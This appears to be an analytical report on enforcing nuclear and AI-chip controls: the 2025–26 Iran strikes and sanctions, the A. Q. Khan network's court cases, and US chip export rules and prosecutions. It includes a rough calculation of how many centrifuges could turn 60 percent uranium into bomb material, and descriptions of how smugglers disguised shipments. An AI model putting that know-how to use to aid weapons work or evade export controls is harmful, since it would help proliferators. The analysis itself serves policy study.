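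Some of these estimates were for different tasks. Rebuilding Fordow and Natanz as they were would take years. Enriching a small amount of surviving uranium in a few surviving machines would take much less time, though how long depends on what Iran had moved or hidden before the strikes. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by David Albright, concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the known plants, as Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reported. Satellite pictures also showed the destruction of plants that turned uranium into gas and into metal, which Rauf counts among the heaviest losses. Iran would also need a new way to make uranium metal, because a bomb's core is made of it.

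### Snapback

Britain, France and Germany had the power to restore the UN sanctions until October 2025, and on 28 August they started the thirty-day countdown. They offered to postpone it for six months if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In early September Iran and the IAEA signed an arrangement in Cairo for resuming inspections, but it set no date for Iran to report on the bombed plants, and the Europeans judged it insufficient. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the fifteen votes, as did a Russian and Chinese attempt to delay their return. The six old resolutions came back into force on 28 September.

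The procedure worked as designed, but the sanctions it restored were weaker than those of 2010. Russia and China said that the restoration had no legal effect, and Iran announced on 18 October that Resolution 2231 had expired and that all the nuclear sanctions had ended with it. The Council can't easily enforce sanctions that two permanent members consider void. In an October 2026 note in its *Country Resources*, the Arms Control Association expected no Council action on a further IAEA decision against Iran, because China and Russia opposed it.

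Snapback also undid the inspectors' recent gains. Iran responded by cutting back its cooperation. In November 2025, after the IAEA's board demanded an account of the uranium, Iran declared the Cairo arrangement void. The three European governments had used their last penalty and had little left to offer or threaten.

The restored UN sanctions added to the American ones, and the Iranian currency collapsed in December 2025. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called this the "grand culmination" of the pressure campaign. Protests spread across the country that winter, and security forces killed thousands of people. Economic pressure had helped bring Iranians onto the streets, but it did not protect them from the security forces or get Iran to make concessions on its uranium.

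### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi present to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes across Iran, killing Khamenei and many other senior officials. His son Mojtaba succeeded him.

At different times the Trump administration said the war was meant to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, bring down its government, punish the killing of protesters and take Iranian oil. Later it concentrated on nuclear talks and on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Iran's leaders therefore doubted, as Saddam had, that any nuclear concession would satisfy an enemy who wanted to overthrow them.

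Nuclear plants were a small part of the target list. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the agency's board, describes damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr. The war therefore provides little evidence of what a second round of strikes can do to an enrichment programme, but a good deal about the wider consequences such strikes can have.

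Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, where they also hit Amazon's data centers. It closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed and the United States began blockading Iran's ports on 13 April. On 17 June the two countries' presidents signed a memorandum of understanding.

*Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) sets out the terms of the agreement. Iran repeated its promise never to "procure or develop nuclear weapons" and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The two sides left enrichment itself for a final deal within sixty days. The United States promised to end all its sanctions as part of that deal, to support a fund for rebuilding Iran and to allow oil sales immediately. Trump told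 *The New York Times* that he might accept a fifteen-year suspension of enrichment instead of the permanent ban he had demanded.

Critics with very different sympathies thought the nuclear terms too loose. The memorandum told Iran to maintain the "current status quo" of its programme without defining it. Acton asks whether digging out buried uranium in the name of safety would break that promise. In *How the MOU's "Nuclear Status Quo" Negates a Good Iran Deal*, written for a Washington group that promotes American-Israeli security cooperation, Ruhe (2026) suspects that the United States may not know what the status quo is. Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programmes, complains that Iran could sell oil immediately while its most dangerous uranium stayed untouched. The interim deal of 2013 had made Iran start diluting its uranium first. The British research group BASIC called the promised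 end of sanctions a major victory for Iran, given that four months earlier the talk had been of regime change and a total ban on enrichment.

Iran gained little from that victory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran closed the strait again three days after the signing, following an Israeli attack in Lebanon. Israel said the memorandum did not bind it, an example of the second-coercer problem that Pauly describes. Attacks on tankers continued, and on 7 July the US Treasury revoked the licence for Iranian oil sales, according to the American defence website War on the Rocks. The United States then launched strikes, Iran retaliated against Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain, and a week later the blockade resumed. The sixty days ran out in August without an agreement, and Trump announced more economic pressure, according to *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (Davenport,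 2026).

ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that by early December the two sides were still exchanging occasional strikes and the talks had stalled. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the June memorandum was still an "available basis" for negotiation if the Americans were serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

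The war has killed thousands of people, most of them in Iran and Lebanon. By November the Pentagon put its own spending at $48.3 billion, which excludes most of the economic cost. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy claims that traffic through Hormuz has fallen by about 95 percent, from more than 3,600 vessels a month to five or six a day. He has an interest in exaggerating, but nobody disputes that the closure caused the largest disruption ever to the world's oil supply. Fuel and fertiliser became more expensive almost everywhere, including in countries with no part in the dispute. In May a drone damaged the electricity supply at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, which had to use diesel generators (IAEA, 2026).

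The war raised prices for Americans, and in November the Republicans lost control of Congress. "The reason we lost is the war," Vice President JD Vance wrote the next day. Trump said he would "do it again because long term, it's the only answer", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Eight days later, Trump said the United States did not need a deal.

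### What the inspectors lost

Before June 2025 the IAEA knew a great deal about Iran's declared plants, although it had been unable to monitor the centrifuge workshops since 2021. Rauf counts hundreds of inspections a year, totalling more than 1,000 days of inspectors' work. The inspectors had tagged the storage cylinders and recorded what each contained. They had also compiled a fairly complete public description of the programme, which Israel and the United States used to help choose their targets.

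The agency's last estimate of the stockpile dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. It put Iran's total enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 percent material and inferred the rest from operating records. News stories often give the 440.9 kilograms as Iran's current stock, but nobody outside Iran can confirm that. Some of the uranium may be under rubble or have leaked, and Iran may have moved some of it or enriched it further.

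The 60 percent stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's 25-kilogram measure if Iran enriches it to weapon grade. Rauf estimates that the stock would fit into as few as sixteen cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across. A few vans could carry them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that 60 percent uranium could technically work in a bomb without further enrichment, but the device would be large and unwieldy, so Iran would more likely enrich it to 90 percent first.

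A rough calculation shows how few centrifuges Iran would need to enrich 60 percent uranium to 90 percent for a bomb. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Making a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 190 units from natural uranium, but only about 2.2 units from 60 percent material, if the plant leaves a fairly rich residue. One bomb needs about 28 kilograms at 90 percent, or about 62 units. A modern Iranian centrifuge probably does about 5 units a year, so a group of 170 would do 850 units a year and produce enough for a bomb in about four weeks, not counting setup time or breakdowns. That is less than 1 percent of the centrifuges Iran had in June 2025, so bombing the other 99 percent would not help much if nobody could find the remaining ones.

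Diplomats and the Institute for Science and International Security think Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is in a tunnel complex that the attackers hit, where Iran had also stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency had also seen regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrances in satellite pictures, which cannot show what the vehicles carry. The institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies another tunnel complex, called Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran could make, assemble and run new centrifuges.

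Inspectors say they have lost "continuity of knowledge". Safeguards work like a company's books, in which each entry builds on an earlier one that somebody checked. The agency's guidelines call for verifying highly enriched uranium every month, but it has not done so for about seventeen months. Even if Iran granted full access tomorrow, inspectors would have to measure what they found, search unstable ruins containing unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds, and decide whether any shortfall was due to accident or theft. Iran could now plausibly attribute missing uranium to the bombing, an explanation it did not have before June 2025.

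Losing information also weakens later threats. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of detection from 0.8 to 0.3 would lower the chance of punishment from 0.3 to about 0.11, even if the enforcer is as willing to bomb as before. Intelligence can replace part of what inspectors saw, and Israel has clearly had very good sources inside Iran. But spies cannot weigh every cylinder, and their governments cannot easily show their evidence to others. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, which suggests that its own information is incomplete.

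Since the war began, Iran has admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia. It told the IAEA in November that talks on wider monitoring could not proceed while Trump kept threatening its nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes an Iranian statement adding that there was no "solid guarantee" that the findings would not guide further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany called this stonewalling and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran is legally bound to admit them, and keeping them out would also help a government with something to hide. Still, its fear is reasonable, because the United States sits on the board that receives the inspectors' reports and could use the uranium's exact location to target a strike.

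### Whether force bought time

The main argument for the strikes is that, seventeen months later, nobody has publicly identified a working enrichment plant in Iran, and Iran is not known to have tried to build a bomb. In early 2025 it had plants that could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb in a few weeks at most. It has since lost those plants, the factories that supplied them, its uranium-metal line and some of its most experienced scientists. The Arms Control Association, which calls the attacks illegal, accepts in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* that they set the programme back. Supporters of the strikes add that the 2015 agreement would have let the cap on centrifuges lapse by 2026, so Iran's opponents would have faced the same choice later, when Iran was richer.

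That last argument is weaker than it sounds. The limits of 3.67 percent enrichment and 300 kilograms of enriched uranium would have run until 2031. With so little material, Iran could not have built a bomb quickly after deciding to, however many centrifuges it added. By American estimates, the agreement kept Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, in exchange for lifting sanctions. The strikes may have set Iran back by up to two years, but they had far greater drawbacks and had to overcome a stockpile that Iran built up after the United States withdrew from the agreement. They look more useful compared with doing nothing in June 2025 than with keeping the agreement in 2018, because they seem to have recovered only part of what it had already secured.

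Critics also say force made a bomb more attractive to Iran. The United States and Israel attacked twice during negotiations, and the second time they killed the man whose religious ruling forbade the weapon. It is unclear whether his son considers himself bound by it. Iranian politicians have called for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they can point to North Korea, which left it, built an arsenal and has not been attacked. The bombing of Osirak in 1981 turned Iraq's poorly organised effort into a determined secret one. Iran has far more trained people than Iraq had then, which by Braut-Hegghammer's reasoning makes it more likely to rebuild.

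No public evidence shows that Iran has decided to build a nuclear weapon. A stronger motive may not lead to one, because Iran's leaders have reason to think that Israeli intelligence would notice an attempt and that another attack would follow before they finished. They may also want a bomb less urgently than their critics assume, because they learned in the war that they could hurt the United States without one by closing the Strait of Hormuz. North Korea's artillery gave it similar protection in 1994.

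The closure of the strait has also changed how credible American threats are. Reuters reported growing speculation in November about new strikes on nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association thought that Trump was unlikely to escalate after an election that many saw as a verdict on the war, and that both parties would probably resist if he did. Iran appears to be keeping inspectors away from its uranium because it takes the threat seriously, but the threat has not persuaded it to hand the uranium over.

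## The Khan network: nuclear smuggling under licensing law and the courts

Iran's first centrifuges at Natanz, and those Libya gave up in 2003, were based on designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Khan worked for Pakistan's government, but most of the people who sold him equipment were private businessmen in countries with working police forces and courts, so governments could act against them without sanctions or bombs. Clever lawyers determined the outcome of several of the cases against Khan and his suppliers, although the commenter on Hernandez's post believed that they seldom determine the outcome of a nuclear ban.

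### How nuclear licensing works

A licensing system forbids an activity to everyone, then allows named people to do it under certain conditions. Under the American Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, nobody may own, hold, transfer, import or export plutonium or enriched uranium without a licence. The regulator must refuse a licence if it finds that granting it would harm national security or put the public at unreasonable risk. Reactors and enrichment plants need their own licences. A wilful breach carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the offender meant to benefit a foreign country. Making or acquiring an atomic weapon carries at least 25 years.

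Knowingly holding plutonium without a licence is a crime, so prosecutors do not have to show that the holder wanted a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no equivalent rule that enforcers can use against states.

Companies need further permission to sell abroad. According to *Export Control Compliance*, a guide from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles permission for nuclear material and equipment, the Department of Energy for technical help to foreign nuclear projects, and the Department of Commerce for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

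National controls achieve little if a buyer who is turned away in one country can buy from another. Seven supplier governments began meeting in London in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device and showed that a country could misuse civil technology. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 participating governments. The group describes its two shared lists in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The Trigger List covers goods "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, and their sale requires IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. The group created the Dual-Use List in 1992, after Iraq had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build items on the Trigger List.

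The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty, no secretariat and no power to overrule a participant. Each government decides on licence applications under its own law. When one refuses a dual-use export, it tells the others, and they agree not to approve the same sale without consulting it. In 2004 the participants added a "catch-all" rule, which requires exporters to get a licence even for unlisted goods that may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. Some countries already had such a rule, but elsewhere a supplier could often stay within the law by selling something slightly different from the listed item. The lists also tend to lag behind what smugglers are buying. Before adding a dual-use item, officials ask whether proliferators have sought it, according to the group.

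### Khan's Dutch case

In 1972 Khan took a job at FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that worked on centrifuges for Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment company. Slijper (2005) recounts in *Key Khan network middleman convicted* that Khan's employers grew suspicious and moved him to another post in 1975, and that he then left suddenly for Pakistan. He soon took charge of the country's centrifuge programme.

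A Dutch government inquiry could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secrets, but it thought he had probably saved Pakistan considerable time in setting up a pilot enrichment plant. The version of the inquiry's report that parliament received in 1980 left out an earlier finding that he had obtained parts of a very advanced centrifuge design, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on nuclear history.

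Prosecutors opened a case in 1981 but did not seek Khan's arrest, because they could not have had him extradited. On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence of taking classified information and sentenced him to four years. Khan appealed, and on 28 March 1985 the appeal court declared the summons void, which annulled the verdict. These dates come from the Rijksarchiefinspectie's *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005), an official inquiry into the court file. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, the summons was void because nobody could be sure Khan had received it. The appeal court did not find him innocent, and prosecutors could have summoned him again, but they dropped the case. The Rijksarchiefinspectie dates that decision to August 1985. Kernenergie in Nederland dates it to June 1986 and says the prosecutors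 thought the events were too long ago.

Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave another explanation thirty years later. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports him saying that American intelligence had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more. He also believed that the Dutch decided not to summon Khan again because of American pressure. This is one man's recollection, and it contradicted an official denial from earlier the same year. If he was right, the Americans gave up an arrest for information that did not keep Pakistan from getting the bomb. The Dutch did detain Frits Veerman, the colleague who had reported Khan, and interrogated him for three days, according to the Dutch Socialist Party (SP).

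In 2004 two of the judges from the 1983 trial asked to see the file, and the archivist could not find it. Dawn's *Dutch court loses Dr Qadeer* reported that one of them, Anita Leeser, suspected the CIA. The Rijksarchiefinspectie could not establish what had happened. It found that the court archive kept no reliable record of which files it had received, lent out or destroyed. The inspectorate said it often came across similar disorder elsewhere. Poor record-keeping is enough to explain the loss, but it does not rule out theft.

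The procedural mistake probably mattered less than it seems to, because Pakistan would not have handed Khan over to serve four years, whatever the appeal court decided. The Dutch had chances to hold him themselves. He kept visiting the Netherlands, at least three times with official permission, after they had barred him. They caught him there in December 1988 and expelled him.

### How the suppliers got round the rules

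Khan's suppliers were easier to reach than he was. In the late 1970s the Dutch company VDT sold Pakistan more than 6,000 tubes that matched the specifications for a centrifuge. The authorities took the company to court and lost in 1984 because they could not prove, as the export law then required, that the tubes had been developed specifically for centrifuges. FDO, Khan's old employer, was acquitted the same autumn. The VDT case fits Katalina Hernandez's fear that companies will exploit the wording of a ban, but the precise wording she favours did not prevent this, because the law was already precise and the sale fell just outside it. The later catch-all rule closes the gap by covering goods according to the buyer's purpose, which brings back the difficulty of proving what the exporter knew.

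Henk Slebos, who had arranged the VDT deal, had studied metallurgy with Khan in Delft. He used front companies in Europe, the Gulf and Pakistan, and hid what his parcels contained and where they were going. In 1983 customs officers at Schiphol airport caught him exporting an American oscilloscope, an electronic measuring instrument, after officials had warned him that it needed a licence. He had addressed it to Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates, but it would have gone on to Pakistan. A court sentenced him to a year in prison. In 1986 an appeal court reduced this to a suspended six-month sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders, because prosecutors had not proved that he intended a nuclear use. He said he dealt with "maybe even a thousand" European companies, most of which presumably thought they were making an ordinary sale.

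From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates also sold to other governments. Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* describes a network of about 50 key people that supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya, and tried to sell to Iraq and South Africa. The network set out to provide Libya with most of an enrichment plant. The work was spread across Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa, Malaysia and the Emirates, so that few suppliers handled enough of the order to make its purpose obvious. The Malaysian manufacturer of many of the parts said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry.

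Malaysia was a convenient place to manufacture because it had no general law on exporting dual-use goods, and Dubai was convenient for changing the paperwork. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's shared control lists help only when customs officers and prosecutors use them, and the network also found people in Switzerland, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, all of which were members by the end of 2000.

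### What the courts did after 2003

The network collapsed in late 2003, when searchers found centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya and Muammar Gaddafi agreed to disarm. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. In other countries, the cases lasted for years. Albright and Rietz give most of the outcomes below, and the Dutch one comes from Campagne tegen Wapenhandel (2009), a group that campaigns against the arms trade.

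| Country | Person | Outcome | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch | 5½ years (2008) | About 2 years |
| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser, Daniel Geiges | Terms of up to 18 years, suspended | Mostly house arrest |
| Switzerland | Urs and Marco Tinner | Prison terms equal to time already served (2012) | Over 4 years for Urs, less for Marco |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner, their father | 2 years' probation (2012) | 5 months |
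| Netherlands | Henk Slebos | 18 months, 6 of them suspended (2009) | Up to 12 months to serve |
| Malaysia | B. S. A. Tahir, Khan's chief middleman | No charge | 4 years in detention |
| Pakistan | A. Q. Khan | Pardon (2004) | Several years of house arrest |

Slebos was sentenced for exporting bearings, pressure gauges, rubber seals and similar goods to a buyer that investigators widely believed to be the purchasing arm of Khan's laboratory. Slijper notes that the Dutch took up the case only after Germany and the United States asked them to in 2001, although the Dutch security service had been watching Slebos since the late 1970s.

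German prosecutors could not prove the most serious charge against Lerch. According to a German diplomat quoted in Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*, the terms of his extradition from Switzerland ruled out treason, and the War Weapons Control Act, which allowed up to 15 years, required proof that he had knowingly worked on a Libyan weapons programme. Tahir, in Malaysia, and Wisser, in South Africa, might have helped to prove this. Lerch pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of illegally exporting vacuum technology. The court was expected to count his time in custody against the sentence and suspend the rest.

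The Swiss case nearly failed because the defendants had also worked for the CIA. Friedrich Tinner, an engineer who had known Khan since the 1970s, and his sons made equipment for the Libyan order. In June 2003 they signed a million-dollar contract with a CIA front company and helped expose the network. When Swiss prosecutors opened an investigation, senior American officials pressed the Swiss government to treat the family leniently. The government then secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence, about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives. It said it was worried about the nuclear information in the files, but Albright and Rietz think it also hoped the prosecution would collapse. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from copies that had survived in other archives or abroad.

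By 2012 prosecutors had enough evidence for a plea bargain. The Tinners admitted that they had knowingly helped Libya's weapons programme, and none of them went back to prison. The judges complained that the penalties came to only a fifth of the maximum. They also thought the family had probably helped the CIA out of fear and for money rather than out of principle. They accepted the deal because so much evidence was gone and the United States had provided no legal assistance, so a full trial might have collapsed.

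Given their own figures, it is hard to agree with Albright and Rietz, whose institute had helped the Swiss prosecutors, that the verdict sends "a strong message of deterrence." They report time in custody for five members of the network, Lerch, Tahir and the three Tinners, which totals roughly 13 years. Averaged over 50 people, that is about three months each. (The total leaves out house arrest and a few dealers whom courts convicted for supplying Pakistan.) The Tinners took in 25.6 million Swiss francs, most of it from Tahir, though some must have gone on materials and wages. The maximum penalties were severe enough to deter a businessman, but most of the network's subcontractors, shippers and trainers never faced a court, so he had good reason to think he would never serve them.

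### Resolution 1540

The Security Council tried to fill the legal gaps with Resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, states' main duty is to make it a crime for any non-state actor to make, acquire, possess, transport or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control exports of related materials and police their borders. The resolution binds every member of the UN, including those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

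Security Council Report (2026), a research group that follows the Council, counted 185 states that had filed a first report on their laws, all but eight of the UN's members. The last full review, in 2022, found significant progress, but the chair of the responsible committee told the Council in November 2025 that full implementation "remains a long-term task", according to the United Nations. A first report mainly lists laws and does not show whether customs officers recognise controlled items or whether anyone prosecutes violations. The committee cannot punish a state that fails to do these things.

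The committee has limited means even for giving advice. *1540 in Focus* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the committee's first technical guide to national export controls, which appeared more than twenty years after the resolution. The committee had no chair when the Council discussed its work in March 2026, so the American delegation gave the briefing. The UK government's *The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all States to fully implement* calls for the committee and its experts "to be able to function properly". The next full review is due by December 2027.

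The resolution has probably had the most effect in the countries that smugglers used for transit and manufacturing. The Emirates passed an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia passed one in 2010. American pressure also contributed to these laws. A smuggler today could not count on the freedom Tahir had in either country.

### What the controls cost the buyers

Licensing mainly affects buyers, so it can be useful even when smugglers receive light sentences. A government that cannot order an enrichment plant openly has to pay middlemen, accept what they deliver and risk being discovered. Nobody has measured well how much this raised the price or how many years it delayed nuclear programs. Some of the best evidence of delay comes from Iraq, where scientists lost time because Saddam Hussein banned sensitive purchases abroad. Libya's failure to get a plant working is weaker evidence, because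 its engineers also lacked skill.

Secret buying also makes the buyer depend on a few people, any of whom may be working for someone else. The CIA paid the Tinners for information and bought specialised valves they had made for Khan's network.

Export controls also give officials a legal reason to stop a shipment. In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded a North Korean freighter and found Scud missiles hidden under sacks of cement. The United States let the ship continue to Yemen because no law prohibited the sale. When Pakistan tested its nuclear weapons in May 1998, Dutch officials at Schiphol airport were holding three consignments bound for the country because they had begun to enforce their export rules more strictly.

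Intelligence officers often want to leave a smuggler in business so that he leads them to others, while prosecutors want to arrest him before he ships anything more. The Dutch watched Slebos for more than twenty years and learned a good deal, but he went on trading. The CIA got a much better result from using the Tinners, because it broke up the Libyan order before Libya had enriched any uranium. By then, though, Pakistan had the bomb, and Iran and North Korea had their centrifuges. Albright and Rietz admire the recruitment of the Tinners but still conclude that cooperation between police forces and intelligence services works better in the long run.

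### Governments that license themselves

Licensing law can restrict companies, their staff and the goods they ship in any country whose government wants to enforce it, but it cannot stop a government's own weapons programme, because that government decides who needs a licence. The U.S. Code bans atomic weapons for every person inside or outside the country "except as provided in section 2121", which authorises the government to build them. Pakistan's enrichment programme was likewise a government project, and Pakistan had signed no treaty forbidding it. Dutch law could make the programme's purchases harder, but Dutch courts had no power to close Khan's laboratory.

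Resolution 1540 leaves the same gap. It defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so how it applies to Khan depends on whether he had permission. Albright and Rietz believe he sold to Iran and Libya without his government's authority, and went beyond what it had allowed with North Korea. Khan confessed to acting alone, then retracted this in 2008. He said the government had known everything and Musharraf had made him a scapegoat. He had obvious reasons to lie both times. Pakistan never let the IAEA or foreign investigators question him, as Arms Control Today noted at the time, so nobody outside the country could test either story.

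In September 2004 Pakistan passed an export control law with prison terms of up to 14 years for the kind of trade Khan had confessed to. Musharraf had pardoned him seven months earlier, and Khan died in 2021 without standing trial.

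## AI chips and models: enforcement by export licence and prosecution

Advanced AI chips come from far fewer sources than centrifuge parts, which Khan's customers could buy from hundreds of ordinary workshops. Nvidia, an American company, designs most advanced AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of Nvidia's. Since October 2022 the United States has used this bottleneck to limit China's compute, through the same kind of export licence that governs nuclear equipment. In June 2026 it applied export law to an AI model, and an American company withdrew its best product within hours.

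### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. An exporter first works out whether its chip is powerful enough to need a licence. The main measure is "total processing performance", roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. So do some weaker chips with high performance for their silicon area, because a buyer could otherwise get round the limit by wiring many of them together.

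The exporter then has to find out where the chips are going, who will use them and who owns that user. BIS reviews the licence application with the departments of Defense, State and Energy, and can refuse it, approve it or attach conditions. After delivery, American officials may visit the buyer to check that the chips are still there.

Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, of up to about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Its harshest measure against a company is a denial order, which cuts the company off from all American exports.

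For most of 2025, BIS applied a presumption of denial to China, refusing applications to export advanced chips unless the exporter gave a strong reason to approve them. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The rule implementing this, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, allows case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and move data to and from memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit just above the chips they wanted to allow. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, well over the limit.

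According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, get the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and check who the customers are and who could use the chips remotely. These conditions are stricter than most exporters face. But the fee gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that its rules treat as a security risk.

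Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, disputes the argument that selling chips to China will keep its companies dependent on American technology. He argues that China subsidises its own chipmakers whatever Washington does, because it expects to be cut off again. He reports that Huawei, China's leading producer, will make only about 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, less than 1 percent of its American competitors' output measured in computing capacity. If that is right, the bottleneck still exists. As of June, the Chinese government had not approved any H200 imports, so the looser American rule had changed little.

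### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a much higher total from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips got through. An AI chip with its share of the server, network and cooling draws roughly 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. The two figures cover different periods, and both depend on piecing together sales records, resale listings and industry gossip, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

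Chinese companies could also avoid the controls legally by renting chips that stayed in another country, such as Malaysia, because export licences apply to chips that cross a border. Bresnick names ByteDance and Alibaba among the companies that have trained models in data centers abroad.

In November 2026 BIS moved to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Because of the risk of diversion, they also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.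 Data centers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off the affected customers.

AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Morrison Foerster describes it as a more conventional hardware control that depends on how the buyer uses the hardware. The difference matters because lawyers disagree about whether using a computer from abroad counts as an export. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. This is good evidence that the rule affects companies that operate openly, but it doesn't show whether the rule affects smugglers.

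### What the prosecutors have done

American prosecutors brought few cases over AI chips before 2025. They have since become busier, and the sums have grown.

| Date | Case | Value of goods | Charge or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Three men in Singapore accused of misleading suppliers about where servers would go | About $390 million | Charged with fraud |
| July 2025 | Cadence, which sold chip-design software to a Chinese military university | About $45 million | Guilty plea, over $140 million in penalties |
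| November 2025 | Four people in the US accused of sending A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand | About $4 million received | Charged with export conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering |
| December 2025 | Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner | At least $160 million | Guilty pleas to smuggling and unlawful exports |
| February 2026 | Applied Materials, which sent chip-making equipment to the Chinese firm SMIC through South Korea | About $126 million | Civil penalty of about $252 million |
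| March 2026 | A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others | $2.5 billion in sales to one Southeast Asian buyer | Charged with export conspiracy and smuggling |

The methods resemble those of Khan's suppliers. In the Hao Global investigation, prosecutors described warehouse workers replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In the Super Micro case, they allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with dummy servers to show inspectors while the real ones went to China. They say at least $510 million worth of servers went there in a few weeks of spring 2025. At around $40,000 a chip, that is about 13,000 chips, which suggests that the low end of CNAS's range for all of 2024 is too low.

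Applied Materials paid the maximum civil fine, twice the value of the goods. A company with a gross margin of about 50% on such a sale gains 50 cents for every dollar of goods it ships and loses $2 if BIS catches it, so the fine deters only if the chance of paying it is above one in four. An established manufacturer with auditors and American staff may well face odds that high. A trading company set up for a few shipments probably does not, and it may have no assets left by the time a court fines it. The threat of prison therefore has to be the main deterrent for the people behind such companies.

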